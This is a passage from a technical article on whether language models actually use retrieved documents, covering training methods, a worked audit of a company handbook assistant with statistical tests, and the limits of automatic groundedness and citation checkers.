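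Here s is an answer's average log-probability per token and m is the required margin, 0.2. Suppose the student reads the new handbook and scores "16" at −1.0 and "12" at −0.7. The penalty is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.5, which pushes the student towards 16. With the old handbook, the same rule pushes it towards 12. A student that ignores the document scores each answer the same with either handbook, so it incurs a penalty with at least one of them.

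The next table gives the results on QASPER for three ways of training on both documents.

| Training on both documents | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation with the added penalty | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| On-policy distillation alone | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| Right answers only | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 |

The full method recovered 3.5 of the 5.3 points (66%) that ordinary distillation had lost on edited papers, and kept 85% of the gain on originals. Across both datasets and both student sizes, it recovered 54–66% of the loss and kept 80–85% of the gain. The student still did worse on edited papers than it had before any training.

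Without the penalty, the second document lowered the bypass rate but did not improve accuracy on edited papers. The student repeated the old answer less often and apparently gave other wrong answers instead.

The last row is harder to explain. A student trained on right answers with one document per question had a lower bypass rate (23.7%) and was more accurate on edited papers (43.8%) than one trained with two. It also beat the full method on both measures. Perhaps training on pairs provides less variety, because the same number of documents covers half as many questions. Pairing undoes much of the harm from on-policy distillation but doesn't clearly help other kinds of training. A developer who cares most about changed documents might train on answers alone and accept 1.7 points less accuracy on the originals.

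Training on pairs of original and edited passages can also improve ordinary accuracy. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) had GPT-4o mini make minimal edits to passages, and kept an edit only if the teacher gave the new answer and the passage made that answer more predictable. With 32 training pairs, T5 students scored 8.77 points higher on TriviaQA than students trained on unedited passages alone. The *Faithfulness-QA* dataset (2026) provides an original and an altered passage for each question.

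Training a model to decline when the document lacks the answer can cause a similar problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found that when the answerable examples came from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, models learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence.

Training with a larger share of answerable examples made models answer too often, while a larger share of unanswerable ones made them decline too often. Most of the 39 existing models tested already leaned towards answering. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions whose evidence was missing, but declined only 7.7% of the same questions when the evidence was present.

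### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

Xu and colleagues got their best results when they gave the teacher, but not the student, a pointer to the evidence. Each question in these runs again had one document.

| Extra help for the teacher | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
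| The decisive passage itself | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Distillation with the decisive passage improved on the untrained student in every column, so training with one document per question doesn't have to weaken a model's use of documents. A teacher that must find one sentence in a long paper probably misses it sometimes and passes on a guess or a remembered answer. This is an inference, because the teacher's own bypass rate wasn't reported. The method also needs people to mark the decisive passage in each training document, as QASPER's annotators did.

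### Faithful and stubborn answers

Another approach trains the model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the ConFiQA dataset for this purpose in *Context-DPO*. They collected facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a short description containing each fact, and then replaced the key name throughout. Some questions depend on a single altered fact, and others on a chain of up to four.

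In one question, the model has to name the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered text, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the US president. The answer faithful to the text is therefore Komšić, while a model that ignores the text and relies on its training would answer Charles III.

The replacement program made some odd mistakes, such as changing "Set in the streets of Mumbai" to "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai" in a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*. It apparently treated "in" as an abbreviation of India.

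The researchers trained models on pairs of faithful and stubborn answers using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(β · [g(faithful) − g(stubborn)])

Here g is how much an answer's log-probability has risen since training began, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as g for the faithful answer increases relative to g for the stubborn one. The table shows how often each model gave the altered passage's answer. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the faithful answers.

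| Model | One fact, before | One fact, fine-tuning | One fact, DPO | Chain, all altered, before | Chain, all altered, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough and that models learn better from the contrast. However, ordinary fine-tuning worked well on ConFiQA in the ParamMute experiments, so the weak result here may be due more to this particular fine-tuning run than to the method.

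### Search during pretraining

Distillation and DPO both adjust a model that has already memorised many facts. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) instead changed pretraining, when a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. They inserted search queries and results into the training documents. For example, a biography might contain a search for Dante's birth date just before it gives the date. The models learned to predict the queries and the original text, but not the search results. The models could often take the next fact from the results, so predicting it depended less on memorisation.

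The researchers compared these models with others trained on plain text using the same amount of computation. After both kinds received the same search-heavy fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter search-trained model answered 39.4% of questions correctly using web search, while the plain-text model answered 36.9% correctly. In another test, which allowed one search per question and scored answers differently, both scored about 37%. Smaller models gained more from search training.

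Researchers gave the models true or false search results about 1,000 facts to measure their reliance on evidence. After fine-tuning, false results gave the false value an average log-probability lead of 0.93 in the largest search-trained model and 0.57 in the plain one. True results also had more effect on the search-trained model, giving the true value a lead of 0.78, compared with 0.46 in the plain model.

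Before fine-tuning, the search-trained model had no such advantage with false results. They gave the false value a lead of 0.75 in that model and 1.00 in the plain model. With true results, the true value led by 0.89 in the search-trained model and 0.48 in the plain one. But the plain model also reached 0.89 when the true results came at the start of the text instead of just before the fact. The researchers did not report this check for the fine-tuned models, so some of the difference between them may come from where the results were placed.

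After fine-tuning, the search-trained model's closed-book accuracy was 5.0%, against 15.4% for the plain model. The gap had been only about 2 points before fine-tuning, so the search-trained model may still have stored many of the facts it needed but learned to depend on a search result to answer.

### Ordinary instruction training

Most developers do not train specifically for document use, but general instruction training can affect it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction datasets and found few examples whose answers depended on text the user supplied. The paper suggests models therefore learn to give such text less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on user text during training improved results on tasks that required reading.

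Safety training may also lead models to ignore documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that removing safety examples from later training made models more faithful to their sources overall. The improvement was mostly on safety-related material, and faithfulness on capability-related material got slightly worse.

These effects may be smaller with full documents. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from three families rejected short false statements much more often than their base models. When the false claim came in a coherent passage with evidence, both the tuned and base models followed it 88–100% of the time.

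### The cost when a document is wrong

In paired training, the two documents disagree, so at least one is usually false, but the student must follow each one. This teaches it to treat the document it is given as always right. Xu and colleagues warn that following an edited document does not generally show that a model is trustworthy, because real evidence can be false or malicious. ClashEval showed that a model sometimes does better to keep its own answer.

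The training in *Context-DPO* also made the model more likely to repeat false information from a passage. On Natural Questions with altered passages, it raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B gave the false answer from 50.8% to 88.9% and lowered the rate at which it gave the true answer from 40.9% to 1.4%. Bi and colleagues count this as success because they are measuring how closely the model follows the passage.

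Without documents, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by at most about 2 points. The models had evidently kept their knowledge but no longer used it to contradict a passage. The paper has no matching test with true passages, so an operator can't weigh this drawback against the benefit of accepting more corrections.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested models on questions that contain a false assumption, which a model should reject. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the plain models handled 5.6–6.5% of these questions correctly and the search-trained models 2.4–3.2%. The difference is only three to five questions at each model size, too few to establish that search training made the models more likely to accept false assumptions.

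Training for document use can also damage unrelated skills. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made the model more faithful to that text but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop, since the score also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

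## Auditing a retrieval pipeline: a worked example

An operator can audit its assistant to measure how often the assistant ignores retrieved documents. In this example, the assistant answers employees' questions about company policies. The company and the audit's counts are invented, but the results credited to named sources are real.

The assistant is an agent that can search the staff handbook, open pages and answer questions. Its prompt tells it to answer only from the handbook. An older edition is on the public web, so the model may have learned the company's rules from it in training. Most of those rules still apply.

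### Choosing the questions first

The auditors draw 200 questions at random from those that employees asked last year, keeping only questions that the handbook answers with a short fact. They fix this list and their main measure before running anything, so that they can't later drop questions that make a favoured prompt look bad. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) likewise wrote down their main measure and planned comparisons before scoring any answers.

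The random draw matters because a hand-picked list of tricky questions can measure accuracy only on those questions, not on similar questions in general. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between these two kinds of accuracy.

For each question, the auditors prepare an edited page that supports a different answer and another page without the deciding evidence. As in the tests by Xu and colleagues, the edit has to update every passage that depends on the changed fact. For example, changing annual leave from 25 days to 28 isn't enough if the page still says someone who works half the year gets 12.5 days.

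Xu and colleagues also made a version with irrelevant text inserted, to check whether answers changed just because the document had changed. The auditors do the same, and run the original page twice to check whether the model's answers vary between identical runs.

### Checking the logs

The auditors first run all 200 questions through the assistant as employees use it, and sort the runs by their saved tool calls.

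| What the log shows | Runs |
|---|---|
| No search | 14 |
| A search, but no page opened | 38 |
| Pages opened, but not the one with the answer | 22 |
| The page with the answer opened | 126 |

The assistant skipped the search in 7% of runs and searched without opening a page in another 19% (38 runs). In 31 of those 38 runs, the search had returned the right page, but the assistant didn't open it. In another 22 runs, the assistant opened only other pages. The search step was at fault in 13 of these, because the right page was missing from the results.

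These counts need only the tool calls and a list of the right pages. Detecting an answer taken from a search snippet is harder because a program has to match names in the answer against the text. Roh and Han used two different programs to find names, and the resulting labels for insufficient reading agreed in 82.1% of cases. They treat runs with no read as the main sign because counting them doesn't require matching names.

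A log can't show whether an opened page affected the answer. To test that, the auditors have to change the page.

### Collecting closed-book answers

Next, the auditors ask the model each question without any pages, using a plain prompt that requests its best answer. The assistant's usual prompt would make the model decline even when it could produce an answer from its training. The closed-book answer matches the current handbook on 70 questions and contradicts it on 50. The model gives no answer on the other 80.

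The auditors use these answers only to identify what the model remembers. They don't compare the accuracy of these answers with that of the assistant's answers, because the two prompts differ, as they did in the comparison that Canedo had to retract. To measure how much the handbook helps, they would need another run with the assistant's own prompt and a note that no pages were available.

### Three versions of each page

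The auditors now switch off the search and put the right page directly into the prompt, along with four other handbook pages. Khan and Bhuyan also gave search agents fixed passages, so that differences in searching couldn't affect their results. The auditors change only the right page between runs, keeping the instruction, the other pages, their order and the model's settings the same.

| Page supplied | Right response | Original answer | New answer | Declined | Other |
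|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original answer | 160 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Edited | New answer | 48 | 110 | 17 | 25 |
| Evidence deleted | Decline | 52 | 0 | 104 | 44 |

After the edit, the assistant still gave the original answer to 48 questions, all of which were among the 160 it had answered correctly. The bypass rate is therefore 48/160 = 30%.

A different sample of questions would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range:

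[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions it covers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 160, the interval is (0.312 ± 0.072) / 1.024, or about 23% to 38%.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the Wilson interval because it stays accurate for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If an audit found no bypass in 20 questions, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of 0 to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0 to 16%.

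The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same page, bad writing on that page could affect all ten, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Xu and colleagues resampled whole papers instead of single questions to deal with this, and the auditors can do the same with handbook pages.

The closed-book answers help to explain the 30%.

| Closed-book answer | Questions | Correct with original page | Kept that answer after the edit |
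|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the handbook | 70 | 68 | 42 |
| Contradicted the handbook | 50 | 34 | 2 |
| None | 80 | 58 | 4 |

The bypass rate was 62% (42/68) when the model already knew the handbook's answer and 7% (6/92) on the other questions, which suggests that memory is the main cause. The auditors should read the six bypasses in the second group by hand, since an edited page may still support the old answer, or the model may have guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

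The bypass rate excludes questions that the assistant answers incorrectly with the original page in the prompt, so it misses some failures that employees already face. On 11 of the 50 questions where the model's memory contradicted the handbook, the assistant repeated the remembered answer despite having that page. One of these answers was the old rule of 12 weeks' parental leave. The auditors report these failures separately, as 22% with an interval of about 13% to 35%.

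When the auditors deleted the evidence, the assistant declined to answer only 104 of 200 questions (52%). It also declined to answer 15 questions when the original page contained the answer. The auditors need both numbers because an assistant that always declined would score perfectly on the first test.

Finally, they try 30 edits that introduce obvious misprints, such as 160 weeks of parental leave. The assistant repeats 24 of these without comment. Reducing bypass could make this problem worse, so the auditors rerun the test whenever they change the prompt.

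### Comparing two instructions

The auditors test three alternatives to the current instruction, using the same questions, pages and answer format. Comparing the bypass rates directly could mislead them, because each instruction's rate covers only the questions the model answered correctly under that instruction.

Suppose one alternative makes the assistant decline on 40 of the original 160 questions, including 24 where it used to keep the old answer. Its bypass rate falls to 24/120, or 20%, even though its behavior on the 120 questions it still answers hasn't changed. For the main comparison, the auditors therefore count how many of all 200 questions the assistant answers correctly with the edited page.

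With the current instruction, A, the assistant gets 110 right. With a new one, B, it gets 128 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 101 | 9 |
| **A wrong** | 27 | 63 |

The 164 questions on which both instructions succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Of the other 36, B wins 27 and A wins 9. If the instructions were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

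p = 2 × [C(36, 0) + C(36, 1) + … + C(36, 9)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.004

C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 36. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.07 and not detect the improvement, because it would not account for both instructions being tested on the same questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact calculation when the results differ on fewer than 25 questions and an approximation otherwise. Here the approximation gives nearly the same p-value, 0.005.

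Testing three alternatives increases the risk that one looks better by luck. Khan and Bhuyan corrected for this with the Holm method, which requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. If the audit's p-values are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.40, only B passes, although 0.03 would have counted as significant in a single test.

The auditors also check whether B does worse than A on the original pages, where B gets 155 questions right and A gets 160. A alone is right on 11 questions and B alone on 6, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.33). But the data would also fit a loss of up to about 6 percentage points with B, so a company that can't accept such a loss needs to test more questions.

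### What groundedness scores measure

Many operators skip these tests and use an automatic groundedness score. Ragas' *Faithfulness* page describes the version in Ragas, an open-source toolkit for testing RAG systems. A language model splits the response into claims and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text:

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved text supports / all claims in the response

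In one of the page's examples, the text gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879, and the response says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The text supports the birthplace but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

The calculation uses only the question, the response and the retrieved text, so it cannot show where the response came from. In another example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place. The response gives the date that appears in the passage and scores 1.0. A model that produced the date from its training data, without using the passage, would get the same score.

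In the audit, if the checker made no mistakes, all 160 correct answers with the original pages would score 1.0, including the 48 that didn't change after the edit. The score would fall on the edited pages, but the auditors already know which answer each of those pages supports and can check for it directly.

DeepEval, another testing toolkit, has a score with the same name but a weaker test. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page, a claim passes if it doesn't contradict the retrieved text, though developers can choose to penalise ambiguous claims. But the FAQ on the same page gives a stricter rule, which counts a true claim as unfaithful if it is missing from the text. Operators should therefore check how the score treats such claims before relying on the score.

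A system can score higher on the weaker test by retrieving nothing. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o mini answer 250 biomedical questions. Its DeepEval faithfulness score was 0.893–0.902 with five search methods. Without any passages, it was 0.978, because there was no text to contradict. Some of the responses without passages were probably refusals, since the prompt told the model to report insufficient evidence and these responses also scored low on answering the question.

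### How accurate the automatic checks are

The evidence is mixed even for the narrower job of judging whether a text supports an answer. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness, and Ragas did the same with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The Ragas scores were slightly higher on average than the experts' and correlated with each expert's at more than 0.77, compared with 0.96 between the two experts. *ragR* (2026), which tests a similar score in three experiments of 30 questions each, reports average errors of 0.06 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

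Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found much larger errors on 208 human-labelled scientific claims. Ragas accepted only 30% of the supported claims and rejected 96% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. Ragas's results may differ here because the scientific material is harder or because of the cutoff for calling a claim supported, since a score can rank answers well even when the cutoff is poorly chosen.

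The choice of checker therefore affects the main result. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, the share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They attribute much of the difference to strict checkers rejecting good citations. When one checker flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60–80% of the time.

They propose setting the cutoff with human labels. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the company wants to catch 90% of such errors. It sorts the checker's support scores for these 99 from lowest to highest, uses the 90th as the cutoff, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. The method works only if new errors resemble the labelled ones. A cutoff set on easy examples to catch 90% of errors caught only 37% of harder ones.

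In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) also found that artificial errors make checkers look better than they are. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on errors a model was asked to produce, but at most 0.671 on errors that arose naturally. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of errors that were flagged.

On their own dataset, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge was right about 75% of the time and did worse on texts longer than 5,000 characters. The task is hard for people too, since trained annotators working individually were about 77% accurate. Newer judges may do better.

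An audit that uses several language models as judges still needs human labels. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six language models judged claims and their cited sources and disagreed on 378 decisions, 115 of which were about whether the source supported the claim. An auditor who uses a judge should have people label a sample from the audit itself.

### Testing where a citation came from

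*Cited but Unused* changed facts, as the audit does, to test whether models had used the passages they cited. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced another test, which copies words from an answer into an unrelated passage and checks whether the model then cites that passage.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

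This happened for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and the rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four datasets. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, showed no clear improvement. The test shows that a few matching words can get a passage cited, but not that the answer came from memory. The added words also gave the cartoon passage some apparent support for the claim.

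The experiment shows why an audit needs an unedited control. In another version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different claim. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them, so the first figure would have been misleading on its own.

*ConSens* (2025) proposes a score meant to detect whether an answer used the supplied text. In pairs of ChatGPT answers, one written with a Wikipedia passage and one without, the answer written with the passage scored higher about 92% of the time. The two answers could differ in content and wording, so this result doesn't show that the score works when the model would write the same text from memory as from the document.

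### Questions outside the collection

The audit's evidence-deleted pages test whether the assistant declines when a page lacks the answer. Know Or Not, the open-source Python library by Foo and colleagues, tests the same behaviour with the search step included. It is the software behind their GPT-4o experiment on government policies, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the source documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each.
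2. The library removes questions that overlap too much in keywords or meaning.
3. For each remaining question, it removes that question and its answer from the collection, then runs the search on the rest.
4. A second model judges whether the assistant declined and, if not, whether its answer was correct.

The company could run this on its handbook without writing the right answers by hand. But the handbook may state a rule on two pages, and if the filter misses the overlap, the assistant can answer correctly from the remaining page. The auditors should therefore read some of the questions the assistant answered. The library also lets people label a sample of responses to check the judge. Foo and colleagues used this feature to refine the judge's prompt and choose GPT-4.1 as its model.

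In that experiment, GPT-4o with the basic prompt declined to answer only 1.8% of questions when it received no documents and 26.6% when it received the whole collection except the relevant entry. Both rates were lower than with five retrieved entries. When it answered, it was at least partly correct only 23–33% of the time, so its guesses from memory were usually wrong.

Foo and colleagues also tried using Gemini with web search to catch the wrong answers. Almost all the answers it flagged were wrong, but it accepted 59% of the answers that were mostly incorrect. A company that runs such a checker on live answers should expect it to miss many errors, partly because the company's private rules may not be on the web.

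### From symptom to first remedy

The auditors change one thing at a time and repeat the relevant test after each change. Once they settle on a version, they test that version on new questions, because repeated changes may have fitted it to the original 200.

| Symptom | How the audit detects it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The log contains no search call | Force a search on subjects whose rules change |
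| No read | The log contains a search but no opened page | Add READ-GATE |
| Page present but not followed | The old answer remains after the edit, or an outdated answer appears with the original page | Reword the grounding instruction and test it on the same model |
| Page arrives after the model has reasoned, and is not followed | The answer matches the earlier reasoning instead of the new page | Have the model reason again, or use a separate answer call |
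| Wrong page followed | The assistant repeats an obvious misprint | Correct the page, and tell the model to report doubtful figures |
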